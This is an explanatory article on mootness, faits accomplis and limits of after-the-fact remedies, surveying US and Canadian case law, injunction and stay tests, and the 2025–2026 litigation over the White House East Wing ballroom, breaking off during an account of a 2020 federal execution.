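# Mootness, faits accomplis and the limits of after-the-fact legal remedies

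## What a court can still do once the act is done

In law, a *fait accompli* is an act that someone completes before anyone with authority to stop it has ruled, so the ruling must deal with its results. Demolitions, deportations, executions, company mergers and tax collections can all be faits accomplis. Courts usually act after the event because a person who claims a wrong must file suit, the other side must have a chance to answer, and a judge must hear both before making a final decision. In most disputes the delay does limited harm, because a judge can still award money for a broken contract or a damaged car long afterwards. However, some acts cannot be undone or compensated with money, and in other cases judges lose the power to rule before they reach the question. The problem takes a new form when people, firms and governments act through AI agents, which are programs that carry out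 tasks on someone's behalf and can finish them in seconds.

In the United States, the Constitution makes this problem harder for federal courts. Article III lets them decide only "Cases" and "Controversies," and judges have drawn two requirements from those words. One is standing, which the Supreme Court restated in *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013): a plaintiff must have suffered, or must face, an actual injury that the defendant caused and that a favorable ruling would probably redress. Los Angeles police officers choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, and he could sue for damages over the choking. But in 1983 the Supreme Court refused him an order against future chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again.

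The other requirement is that the dispute last until the case ends. Mootness is the rule that a court must drop a case once no order it could make would affect the parties' dispute. If a tenant sues to stop an eviction and then moves away for a new job, her case is moot unless she is also asking for something else, such as her deposit.

### An election that had already taken place

Lawrence Mills, a resident of Richland County, South Carolina, sued the county's supervisor of registration on April 19, 1895. The state was about to elect delegates to a convention that would rewrite its constitution, and Mills claimed that unconstitutional registration rules had kept him off the rolls. He wanted an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires conduct, to stop the supervisor from giving the registration books to the election managers. The trial court granted a temporary injunction as soon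 as he filed, but an appeals court dissolved it on June 11. Voters chose the delegates on the third Tuesday of August, Mills appealed on September 4, and the convention assembled the following week.

In *Mills v. Green* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Mills's appeal without deciding whether the registration rules were lawful. Justice Horace Gray wrote that a court must dismiss an appeal when, through no fault of the defendant, an event makes it impossible to grant the plaintiff "any effectual relief whatever". Effectual relief means any order, even a partial one, that would still make a practical difference to the party seeking it. By autumn, an order about the use of registration books in August could no longer make such a difference. The convention went on to adopt a constitution that shut most of the state's Black citizens out of voting.

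Gray thought a court could sometimes still grant a remedy after the act was complete. If a defendant learns of a suit to stop a house or a railroad and carries on building, the court can still make him undo the work or pay damages. It grants no relief when the plaintiff himself caused the intervening event, or when the event came from a power neither side could control. Gray put the election in the latter group because statute fixed its date. The distinction is sound as far as it goes, but Mills had won the emergency order he needed and then lost it on appeal, and the June ruling, right or wrong, became final in practice on election day.

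A group of Virginians went to court ten days after the congressional election of November 4, 1902. In *Jones v. Montague* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed their case because no court order could by then undo what they had asked the judges to prohibit.

### When some relief remains

The phrase "any effectual relief" turned out to favor plaintiffs. In the 1980s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted two tapes of conversations between Church of Scientology officials and their lawyers. A federal district court ordered the court clerk who held the tapes to produce them. The Church appealed but failed to get the order suspended, and the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot because the IRS already had the copies.

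The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that dismissal aside in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992). Justice John Paul Stevens conceded that no court could withdraw the knowledge agents had gained from the tapes. But a court could still order the IRS to return or destroy its copies, and the possibility of that partial remedy kept the case alive, even though it addressed only the lesser injury, the government's continued possession of private records. The Church had also suggested an order against any future use of the information, but Stevens did not rely on it because nobody could be sure that the IRS would use the information at all.

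*Chafin v. Chafin* tested the rule in a dispute between Jeffrey Chafin, an American soldier, and Lynne Chafin, a British citizen, over where their daughter should live. In October 2011 a federal court in Alabama found that the girl's habitual residence was Scotland and granted her mother's petition for her return under the Hague Convention on child abduction, which requires the prompt return of wrongfully removed children. The father immediately asked the judge to suspend the order. The judge refused, and mother and daughter left the country within hours. The appeals court dismissed the father's appeal in one paragraph, reasoning that a court becomes powerless once the child is abroad.

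Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, writing that American courts still had authority over the mother and could order her to bring the girl back and punish her if she refused. "No law of physics" prevented the child's return, he wrote. The mother had argued that Scotland would ignore such an order. Roberts answered that courts often decide cases whose practical effect is uncertain, and that a claim against a bankrupt defendant, for example, does not become moot because he cannot pay. The father also wanted to cancel an order that he pay more than $94,000 in costs, legal fees and travel expenses, which was a second reason to keep the case open.

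The mother also argued that no American court had legal power to order a "re-return" at all. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a question about whether the father should win, which the lower courts would have to answer later. The bar for staying in court is low because a party who defeats a claim of mootness gains only the right to go on arguing. The court may still find that the remedy does not exist and leave the completed act as it was.

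### Disputes that end too soon, and defendants who stop

Some disputes are so short that they end before any court could decide an appeal. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads, had ordered a terminal company in Galveston, Texas, to stop favoring one exporter of cotton seed products, E. H. Young. Young had a pier to himself for $15,000 a year, while the ordinary charges, according to the Commission, would have been $42,000. The order was to last at least two years from November 1908. When the lawyers argued the company's appeal in December 1910, the two years were over, and the Commission asked the justices to dismiss the appeal.

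They refused. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Pacific Terminal Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911), Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that short orders of this kind were "capable of repetition, yet evading review", and that agency and railroads alike could otherwise go for years without a ruling on their rights. The company then lost on the merits. Pregnancy is the most familiar later example. It lasts about 266 days, less than the usual appeal, and in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Court declined to treat the end of the plaintiff's pregnancy as the end of her case. (The Court has since overruled *Roe*, on the right to abortion.)

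The exception applies only if the dispute is inherently limited in duration and there is a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same type of order again, according to the law firm Severson's note on an employer's appeal against a labor injunction. Marco DeFunis failed the second condition. A law school had rejected him, but a court let him study there while he sued, and by 1974 he was a few months from graduating. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because he would never need to apply again. A plaintiff who meets both conditions gets a rule for the next occasion, but the exception does not reverse what has already happened. McKenna distinguished it from cases in which the defendant had completely carried out the act and a judgment could change nothing.

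Another exception covers defendants who stop the challenged conduct after being sued. In the 1890s, railroads dissolved an association that the federal government was challenging under the antitrust laws, and the Supreme Court decided the case anyway. A modern case involved Yonas Fikre, an American citizen whom the government had put on its No Fly List. By his account, which the government did not contest at that stage, FBI agents offered to help remove him from the list if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and later sued. In May 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case. It later submitted an official's statement that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information".

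In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Yonas Fikre's challenge to his placement on the No Fly List was not moot, even though the government had removed him and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct must prove that nobody can reasonably expect it to recur, and the declaration did not address whether Fikre could be relisted if he attended a particular mosque or again refused to become an informant. Justice Neil Gorsuch called this burden "formidable" and explained that a defendant could otherwise suspend its conduct, win dismissal, resume, and repeat the cycle as often as necessary. Fuller evidence could still lead to dismissal, and the government did not have to admit wrongdoing. This voluntary-cessation exception to mootness also offers little against a defendant who has already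 finished what he set out to do and has no reason to resume.

A live claim for money also keeps a case going. This follows from the ordinary rule, because money is effectual relief, though lawyers often list it among the exceptions. When the House of Representatives refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell in 1967, his claim for back pay kept his case alive after that Congress ended. In another railroad case, on lumber rates, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1911 that the expiry of a rate order did not end the dispute while someone might still owe reparation for charges under it. Mills had asked for no money, only for relief that had to come by a certain date.

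### Canada's discretion

American judges and scholars disagree about how much of the mootness doctrine the Constitution requires. If Article III forbids rulings in moot cases, it is hard to see how judges can make an exception because the question may come up again. Some therefore regard mootness as partly a rule of prudence, a view Canada has openly adopted.

Joseph Borowski, an anti-abortion campaigner from Saskatchewan, argued that the fetus has a right to life and that Canada's abortion law was too permissive and violated it. The Supreme Court of Canada had already struck down that law in another case for restricting women too much when it heard his case in October 1988. Its judgment in *Borowski v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1989) describes mootness as a "general policy" that judges enforce unless they choose to depart from it. They first ask whether a concrete dispute still exists.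 If it does not, they decide whether to hear the case anyway.

*When is an appeal moot*, published on Mondaq by lawyers who argued such an appeal, lists three factors that guide a court in choosing whether to decide a moot appeal. The court considers whether the parties are still real adversaries, whether the question deserves scarce court time (a problem that recurs but always ends quickly may well deserve it), and whether a ruling would intrude on the legislature's role. In Borowski's case, the court found the appeal moot and chose not to decide it. Canadian governments can also put hypothetical questions directly to their highest courts. American federal judges would have to decline such questions, although some state courts can answer them. The wider Canadian discretion helps to settle the law before a similar act occurs, but it gives judges there no better means than American judges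 have of reversing an act already done.

### Remedies after the event

Suppose that the case is alive and the plaintiff wins. Four kinds of remedy are then available, and each has its own obstacles.

Damages are money awarded to compensate for loss. They do not require restoring the earlier situation, so they are the most widely useful remedy after a completed act. They work poorly when the loss has no sensible price, as with a vote or a year of a child's life, and a defendant without assets may never pay.

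When the defendant is a government, the larger obstacle is immunity, which protects some defendants from liability even if they broke the law. No one can collect money from the United States unless Congress has consented, as it has for contracts and for many ordinary injuries, with an exception for officials' policy choices. The states have similar protection in federal court. Individual officials usually escape personal liability unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, and judges, prosecutors acting in court and presidents acting in office have stronger protection still. Courts can often get around these immunities by ordering an official to stop an unlawful practice, but such an order is no use once the practice has ended and the harm is complete. A plaintiff can then be denied both an injunction, because it is too late, and damages, because the defendant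 is immune.

Restitution requires a party to give back what it received. If a court orders one company to pay another and an appeals court later reverses, the recipient ordinarily has to return the money. The remedy depends on finding the property and whoever holds it. Money may have passed through several hands, the recipient may be insolvent, and governments commonly set short deadlines for refund claims. Settlement or payment can also end a case. Gray's opinion in *Mills* lists several tax disputes that the U.S. Supreme Court had dismissed because the taxpayer paid while the suit was pending.

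Vacatur is a court's cancellation of a government decision or of a lower court's judgment. Jeffrey Chafin sought it for the order on expenses. Vacatur changes only legal status, so it can have little practical effect. Vacating a demolition permit, for example, does not rebuild a house that has already been torn down. Judges also hesitate to harm reliance interests, which are what people stand to lose because they planned on an act remaining valid, and they sometimes leave an unlawful decision in force while the agency corrects it. When a case becomes moot on appeal, the higher court will often vacate the ruling below so that it does not bind a party who never had the chance to get it overturned.

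Orders to restore come closest to reversing the act. They can require a defendant to reinstate an employee, return a child or pull down a building. In 1981 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss landowners' suit over a line of transmission towers even though the line was finished, because the towers still stood in their fields and a judge could order them removed. Otherwise, the court observed, an agency could ignore environmental law, build before a case got to court and then argue that the case was moot.

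Legislatures can take this remedy away. In May 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling obstructed shipping and that its owners must raise or remove it. That August, Congress authorized the bridge as it stood. A storm blew it down in 1854, and the owners began to rebuild on the old plan. Pennsylvania obtained an injunction from a single justice, but the owners ignored it and finished the bridge by November. The Court then held that the act of Congress had made the bridge lawful. It dissolved the injunction, refused to punish the owners and let Pennsylvania recover only its costs from the earlier case.

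An order to restore must also bind the right defendant. Opponents of incorporating the village of North Tarrytown, New York, sued the people who had signed the notice and the officers who would run the vote. By the time the state's highest court ruled, the village existed and had its own officers. The village was not a party, and an injunction against the original defendants would have had no effect on it.

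### Orders that hold matters still

Because of these obstacles, the outcome often depends on what happens before final judgment. American courts can issue four main kinds of order to keep an act from becoming a fait accompli.

| Order | What it does | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order (TRO) | Holds matters still in an emergency until the court can hear both sides | Days; a federal TRO issued without notice to the other side lasts up to 14 days, and a judge may extend it once for good cause |
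| Preliminary injunction | Forbids or requires conduct while the lawsuit is pending | Until final judgment, often months or years |
| Stay | Suspends a judgment, an injunction or an execution | Usually until an appeal ends |
| Administrative stay | Suspends the same things briefly while judges consider a request for a longer stay | Hours or days, sometimes longer |

The Scientology tapes passed through two of these stages. In November 1984 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order that required the IRS to file its first copies of the tapes, and all related notes, with the court. The copies later went back to the clerk. The Church lost control of the tapes years afterwards, when it failed to get a stay.

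Anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must satisfy the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises. The plaintiff must show that:

1. he is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the case itself;
2. he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardships between the parties tips in his favor;
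4. an injunction is in the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment, usually one for money, could not remedy. In *Winter*, the lower courts had accepted only a possibility of such harm, but the Supreme Court required that it be likely. The justices vacated two provisions of an injunction that had restricted the Navy's sonar off southern California, according to ELR, an environmental law reporter.

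For stays the test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case that also contains a much-criticized assumption about people the government has already deported. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated its four factors in *Chafin*:

1. a strong case by the applicant that he will probably win;
2. irreparable injury to him if the court refuses the stay;
3. any substantial injury that a stay would do to the other parties;
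4. the public interest.

The two tests largely overlap, and both put the burden on the person who wants the pause. A judge applying either one must predict, sometimes within hours, the result of a case that nobody has yet argued in full. Lawyers have since disagreed about how the factors apply when work is already under way, as at the White House East Wing.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in 1984 that a stay is warranted if the normal course of an appeal might otherwise make the case moot. Roberts warned in *Chafin* that if a child's departure ended every appeal, judges would grant stays as a matter of course, and children who ought to go home would wait months for hopeless appeals to end. Only about 15 percent of Hague Convention cases went to appeal, and a guaranteed stay would encourage more appeals. The winning parent would also have a reason to flee with the child before the other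 parent could file. Roberts preferred to keep the appeal alive after the return and to have courts weigh each stay on the four factors. His solution depends on the act being reversible, as a child's return to Scotland is. It is not available for an execution, where Burger's reasoning is much stronger.

### Four ways in which a completed act escapes correction

People often call all of these situations "too late", but they have different causes and call for different precautions.

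Sometimes no one can physically undo the act. A court cannot revive an executed prisoner, and it could not make IRS agents forget anything they had learned from the tapes. A court may be able to award damages afterward, unless immunity bars them, but only an order issued before the act can prevent the loss.

In other cases the act may be reversible, but the court can no longer decide the dispute. South Carolina could have held its election again, but Gray dismissed the appeal because no relief "within the scope of the bill" remained, and the bill concerned only one supervisor and one election day. Missed deadlines and absent defendants produce the same result, as at North Tarrytown. It is largely up to the plaintiff to guard against this. Requesting damages at the start, or an order to reverse whatever the defendant does in the meantime, can keep a dispute alive after the event.

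A court may also have the power to undo an act but decline to use it, usually because innocent people have since relied on the act. Bankruptcy law has a doctrine of this kind called equitable mootness. The name is confusing because courts apply the doctrine when relief is still possible. Reliance grows with time, so a defendant who acts quickly and then waits strengthens his position as others build on what he has done.

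Finally, some acts are ones nobody is entitled to challenge. If a federal agency spends money unlawfully, an individual taxpayer can seldom sue, because the loss falls on all taxpayers alike. The payment may be easy to trace and recover, and a judge might well find it illegal, but she cannot rule on it without a plaintiff who has standing. Congress can sometimes give a particular group a right to sue, provided that its members have a concrete injury of their own. Otherwise the correction has to come from Congress, the voters or the agency itself.

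## The White House East Wing, 2025–2026

On July 31, 2025, the White House announced that it would build a 90,000-square-foot ballroom, paid for by private donors, on the site of its East Wing. In the press release, it promised that President Trump would work with "the appropriate organizations" to preserve the building's history. In August the National Park Service, which looks after the White House grounds, found that the ballroom would "dominate" the east side of the grounds and permanently change the view from Lafayette Square, but it did not publish its assessment. In October a crew demolished the entire East Wing.

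The crew demolished the East Wing in only three days, according to Millett and Garcia (2026) in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, the majority opinion of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) dates the end of the demolition to December. On either account, nobody sued in time to save the old building, and the lawsuit that followed was about the new one. The plaintiff, the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, relied on a 1912 law that forbids any new building on federal parkland in the capital "without express authority of Congress", which Congress had not given.

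The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* and the Supreme Court's docket give the dates of most of the rulings. Court papers and press reports show how far construction had progressed by then.

| Date | Event | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | White House announces the ballroom | East Wing still standing |
| October | Trust asks the Park Service to pause and gets no reply | Crew demolishes the East Wing |
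| December 12 | Trust sues | East Wing gone |
| December 17 | Judge refuses a TRO | Underground work under way; above-ground design unfinished |
| February 26, 2026 | Judge refuses a preliminary injunction | Above-ground work still at least a month off |
| March 31 | Judge grants the injunction but suspends it for 14 days | Practically nothing above ground |
| April 16–17 | Judge narrows the injunction; appeals court suspends it the next day | Builders free to start above ground |
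| August 7 | Appeals court upholds the injunction 2–1 but leaves it suspended until August 21 | About 65 percent complete, by the government's count a week later |
| August 21 | Chief Justice Roberts suspends it again | Work continues |
| August 31 | Supreme Court stays it, 5–4 | Frame due for completion in November |
| November 4 | Trump watches the last steel beam go up | Frame complete or nearly so |

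### Too early in December

The Trust first asked Judge Richard Leon of the federal district court for a temporary restraining order. Government lawyers replied that the request was premature because architects were still designing the visible part of the building, above-ground structural work would not start before April 2026, and nothing underground would be irreversible. On December 17 Leon refused the order because he saw no "sufficiently imminent risk" to the Trust's members, who objected to having to look at the ballroom. He also warned that if the underground work dictated the ballroom's size, the government should be prepared to take it down.

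Courts require imminent harm because an emergency order restrains a defendant before the plaintiff has proved its case. If the harm is four months away, the judge has time to hear more evidence. Leon's refusal was reasonable given what the government had told him. But the requirement leaves plaintiffs only a short period to act. If the Trust had sued in August 2025, with little more than a press release to go on, it would probably have met the same objection. In October it had three days, which is less than most plaintiffs need to hire lawyers and draft a complaint.

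A plaintiff who waits too long faces the opposite objection, because judges treat unexplained delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), the federal appeals court in New York threw out a preliminary injunction over a bank's name because Citibank had waited ten weeks to sue after learning directly of its rival's plans. The Trust filed about seven weeks after the demolition and could point to its unanswered letter to the Park Service to explain part of the delay. The Supreme Court majority did not hold the timing against it.

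The Trust lost more time over its choice of claims. It had sued the Park Service under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. The government answered that the Executive Residence, the office that runs the president's home, was directing the project, not the Park Service, and that the Residence was not an "agency" under the statute. On February 26 Leon accepted that argument and refused a preliminary injunction. He noted that the Trust had not pleaded that officials were acting beyond any power Congress had given them.

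The Trust added that claim within days. The government then argued that the Park Service had authority to build the ballroom after all. At a hearing on March 17, Leon complained of "shifting theories" and promised to try to rule before above-ground work began, according to Law360's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*. He did so, issuing an injunction on March 31. The Trust's lawyers later pointed to a photograph that Trump posted on April 2, which showed essentially no construction above ground. The months of argument over claims and defendants had not yet harmed the view the Trust was trying to protect.

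Two federal bodies also reviewed and approved the ballroom's design, the Commission of Fine Arts on February 19 and the National Capital Planning Commission on April 2, according to The Cultural Landscape Foundation, which opposes the ballroom. The East Wing had been demolished months earlier, so it was too late for either body to ask the president to keep it.

### An injunction that never took effect

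Leon suspended his order for 14 days so that the government could appeal. On April 11 the appeals court extended the suspension by a week and sent the case back to him, because the judges could not reconcile the government's claims of harm with the evidence. The government said the injunction endangered security, but the order already exempted work that safety and security strictly required. The government also complained that the site would stay open longer, although its own plans showed more than two years of construction.

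When the case returned to Leon, the government argued that the ballroom and the bunker beneath it were "inseparable", so the security exemption covered the entire project. In January its lawyers had described the two as independent. Leon rejected the new argument on April 16 and clarified the order. The government could keep building underground, cover and protect what it built there, and do whatever was strictly necessary to keep the president and the site safe, but it could not build the ballroom above ground.

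The next day the appeals court issued an administrative stay, which normally lasts only hours or days. This one lasted 18 weeks, including the two weeks the court allowed for an application to the Supreme Court. The judges expedited the appeal and decided to consider the government's request for a longer stay along with it. When they ruled on the appeal in August, they dismissed the request as moot. As a result, no court decided until August 31 whether the government had met the four-part test for a stay.

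A stay of an order to stop building lets the defendant keep changing the site, even though lawyers often say that stays preserve the status quo, as a stay of execution does. The appeals court heard argument on June 5 and ruled on August 7, which was quick by its own standards but slower than the construction.

When the government applied to the Supreme Court on August 13, it said the project was 65 percent complete. According to News From The States, the filing described a concrete-and-steel structure five stories deep and 70 feet high, a crew of 250 working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and $200 million spent or committed. Solicitor General D. John Sauer, the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court, wrote that the lower courts' stays had taken the work "beyond the point of return". Joshua Fisher, who manages the project for the White House, declared that if a court ordered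 the building altered or taken down, "there would be no way to do so." CBS News' *Supreme Court temporarily allows White House ballroom construction to continue* quotes both statements.

In *Opposition to Petitioners' Application for a Stay*, the Trust's lawyers, Heuer, Casassa and colleagues, used the same facts to argue the opposite. They accused the government of trying to "outrun judicial review" and turn an illegal project into a fait accompli. They argued that by claiming the concrete would soon be "virtually impossible to deconstruct", the government had admitted that the harm to their client was irreparable. They proposed a timetable under which the Supreme Court could have heard the whole case in October or November. An injunction would then, they argued, have delayed the building by weeks or months, when it would not be usable until shortly before Trump's term ended in January 2029.

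Sauer instead said the long shifts were meant to keep the project ahead of schedule and under budget. The pace alone cannot show which explanation is true. But the government had also told the appeals court that stopping the project would have been improper "even on day one". If so, the amount of concrete in the ground made no difference. The appeals court's majority replied, in a passage that Law & Crime quotes, that a claim to be beyond the reach of any court "flouts our constitutional order."

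### Looking at the White House

On August 31 five justices stayed the injunction in an unsigned opinion. They expressly declined to decide whether the project was lawful. They found that the government would probably show that the Trust lacked standing, and that the other factors also favored a stay.

The Trust's standing depended on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who lives two miles from the White House. She walks through the surrounding park to look at the buildings and expected to visit about once a month. She objected that the ballroom's height and bulk would overshadow a house whose builders had meant it to look modest. The majority saw this as distaste for a government action, and earlier cases had held that distress or disagreement is not a concrete injury. If offense were enough, nearly anyone could challenge nearly any government project. Her expertise did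 not help, because standing does not depend on how much a person cares about a subject.

Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. He first addressed the question the majority had left open, writing that the construction was "likely unlawful". The government had relied partly on a statute under which Congress had provided $2,475,000 that year for maintenance at the president's residence. Roberts did not think the statute allowed the president to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in donations on replacing the East Wing.

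Roberts then argued that Hoagland had a personal interest at stake. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court accepted that wanting to see an animal, such as a particular crocodile, is an interest that can support standing. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it wrote that harm to a plaintiff's "mere esthetic interests" is enough. Roberts complained that, after the ruling, "I want to look at a crocodile" could support a lawsuit but "I want to look at the White House" could not.

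The majority answered that *Lujan* treats such an interest as necessary but not sufficient. It added that successful environmental plaintiffs had lost more than a view, because pollution had stopped them from fishing or swimming in a river. Roberts replied that people enjoy a historic building mainly by looking at it.

Roberts has the stronger argument, though his crocodile example overstates it. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* and *Summers* both lost for other reasons, so the Court did not need those sentences to decide either case. But the majority's precedents mostly concerned people who objected to a policy, such as taxpayers and doctors, whereas Hoagland was a regular visitor who would lose a particular view. The law professor Steve Vladeck considers the ruling impossible to reconcile with *Lujan*. He also writes that he had feared this outcome since August 21, when Roberts himself issued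 the administrative stay that allowed construction to continue for the ten days before his dissent.

### The government's harm and the Trust's

The majority found two kinds of harm to the government. One was the injunction itself, because a court that probably lacks authority over a case should not give orders to another branch of government. Under this reasoning, standing counts twice, because a plaintiff who will probably fail on standing loses on the first part of the test, and the order she has already won also counts as harm to her opponent.

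For the rest of the harm, the majority relied on sworn declarations by the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Secret Service, among others. The Secretary of the Army said that the ballroom's "height and mass" were crucial to shielding the bunker from impacts. Other officials said that each day of delay impaired the president's protection, and that longer construction gave foreign spies more time to study the site. The majority weighed this against the offense that one Trust member would suffer from seeing the building, and did not think the balance was close. It cited *Winter*, in which the Navy's need to train with sonar had outweighed the plaintiffs' interests in wildlife and recreation.

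Judges seldom second-guess military officials on what a bunker needs, but in this case the government had contradicted itself. Roberts pointed out in a footnote that the government had told Leon its underground work rested on security concerns "independent of the above-grade construction". The majority did not discuss that statement, and it gave no weight to the Park Service's own finding of permanent damage to the historic setting, which the appeals court had treated as proof that the harm was real.

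A government has a stronger claim when Congress has already ranked the competing interests. On November 9, 2026, the Supreme Court stayed an injunction against border barriers in the Big Bend area of Texas. FOX 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall construction to proceed, pauses injunction* reports that the halt was costing the government nearly $500,000 a day that it could not recover. The justices reasoned that Congress, by letting officials waive environmental laws there, had put fast construction ahead of the kind of harm the plaintiffs alleged. No such law covered the ballroom, and the 1912 statute weighed against construction.

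The Texas figure is also the right kind of cost to count, because an injunction causes the daily expense of idle crews and machines. Of the $200 million spent or committed on the ballroom, the part already spent was gone whether or not the judges stopped the work, so it could not be a reason for either choice. Past spending matters only if it changes what happens next, for instance because a half-built frame is more dangerous to abandon than an empty site. The majority did not mention the $200 million, but it listed the structural risk of leaving "a partially completed superstructure".

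The government built most of that superstructure after Leon had forbidden it, under stays it had requested. Courts of equity traditionally give less weight to hardship that a party brings on itself, and in *Mills v. Green* Justice Gray accepted that a court can make a defendant undo what he builds once he knows of the suit. The government could reply that it built with a court's permission. An appeals court can avoid this dispute by granting a stay on the condition that the builder not later cite work done under it as a reason to let him finish. The administrative stay of April 17 seems to have carried no such condition, and four months later the government was citing that work as its reason to be allowed to finish.

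### Weighing two possible mistakes

Lawyers and economists have tried to make this kind of balancing more exact. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that a judge who rules in a hurry will sometimes be wrong, and should choose the course that risks the least irreparable loss. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into algebra in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

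P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win in the end. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The left side is therefore the expected harm from refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from granting it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge gives the Trust a 60 percent chance of winning. Before building starts, she puts the harm from a permanent ballroom at 100 units and the burden on the government of waiting at 20. When the work is 65 percent complete, she assumes the existing frame will never come down, so an injunction can prevent only the remaining 35 units of harm. By her estimate, the burden of stopping has risen to 60, because someone has to secure the frame and protect the bunker.

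| Stage | Hp | Hd | Cost of refusing (0.6 × Hp) | Cost of granting (0.4 × Hd) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 100 | 20 | 60 | 8 | Grant |
| 65 percent complete | 35 | 60 | 21 | 24 | Refuse |

The law and the strength of the case are the same in both rows. Before construction began, the Trust needed only about a 17 percent chance of winning to get the order. With construction 65 percent complete, it needs about a 63 percent chance. A defendant who expects the judge to reason this way therefore benefits from building quickly.

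Either of two changes to the assumptions would reverse the second result. If engineers could still remove the frame but not the finished building, stopping now would preserve the chance to undo everything. Hp might then be 80 instead of 35, and the judge would grant the order by 48 to 24. If she instead left out the extra costs that the government created by building after the first injunction, Hd would return to 20 and she would grant the order by 21 to 8.

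The Supreme Court majority differed from Leon mainly over P, the probability that the Trust would win. If a judge puts that probability at only 10 percent because she thinks the Trust probably lacks standing, then even with the site still empty, the expected harm is 10 from refusing the order and 18 from granting it. She would refuse it on the first day. On the majority's view of standing, the Trust would therefore have lost however slowly the government had built.

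The main objection to the rule is that the judge has to make up the numbers. Nobody can express the loss of a historic view and a risk to the president's safety in the same units, and an early estimate of who will win is often little better than a guess. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, predicted that lawyers would bring calculators to court and present ordinary arguments as mathematics. Posner had offered the formula as an aid to thinking about the traditional factors, and it is useful for showing that harm can fall on both sides and that a strong case can make up for a smaller harm. But it doesn't give a way to determine whether Hp should be 35 or 80, and in this example the answer depends on that choice.

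*Winter* requires a plaintiff to show she is likely to win, and a 17 percent chance would not satisfy most judges, however large the harm. Federal appeals courts still disagree about how far a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another.

### The building since August

The builders have kept to their schedule. According to court documents cited by PBS, the frame was due to be finished in November 2026, much of the facade in April 2027 and the whole project in August 2028. CBS News' *Trump touts White House ballroom in first appearance since GOP midterm losses* reports that on November 4, the day after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump signed the last steel beam and watched workers lift it into place. By November 12, aerial photographs showed a building that appeared to dwarf the original White House, according to *New photos revealing extent of Trump's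 ballroom raises concerns* (Gibbs, 2026).

The Supreme Court's stay is still temporary and will end automatically if the justices decline to hear the government's appeal. Leon's injunction would then take effect, but it only forbids further building above ground. It does not order anything removed, so a frame would remain beside the White House, perhaps without a facade. Buehler (2026) reported on November 10, in *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*, that the government has asked the Court to make the stay permanent without further litigation.

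Congress may have a better claim than Hoagland, since the president did not seek its permission. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Miles Taylor, a former Trump administration official, has proposed that they sue, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Aide Says Loophole Could Sink Trump's Ballroom*. His model is a lawsuit that the House brought over health insurance subsidies it had never funded. A federal trial judge ruled for the House in 2016, but the parties settled before an appeals court decided the case.

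That precedent concerned public money, whereas Trump says donors are paying for the ballroom. But the Daily Beast relays a *Washington Post* report from June that the contractor's internal estimate was $600 million, half of it from taxpayers. If that is accurate, Congress's case is stronger.

Congress could also pass a law to halt the work or require its removal, just as it passed one in 1852 to save the Wheeling bridge. But Trump told reporters that he has "the power of the veto", and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

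## Execution dates and last-minute stays

A court has to act on a condemned prisoner's claim before he dies, whereas engineers could still take down the frame of the White House ballroom, at great expense. The government usually decides how long the prisoner has. Depending on the state, a governor, a judge or a prison official sets the execution date, and the Justice Department sets it in federal cases. The execution goes ahead unless a court intervenes.

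### The night of July 13, 2020

Daniel Lewis Lee murdered a family of three in Arkansas in 1996. The government planned to execute him at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, 2020. It would be the first federal execution in 17 years. His victims' relatives had won a delay because traveling to witness the execution would expose them to the coronavirus, but an appeals court overturned the delay on July 12, according to CBS News' *U.S. carries out the first federal execution in 17 years*.

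On Monday morning Judge Tanya Chutkan of the federal district court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction against Lee's execution and three others. Lee's was less than seven hours away, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *US Supreme Court says lethal injection executions can go ahead* (2020). The government planned to use a single drug, pentobarbital, which the prisoners' experts said floods the lungs and causes a feeling of drowning. The government's experts answered that this happens only after the prisoner is dead or unconscious. Chutkan found the prisoners' evidence much stronger.

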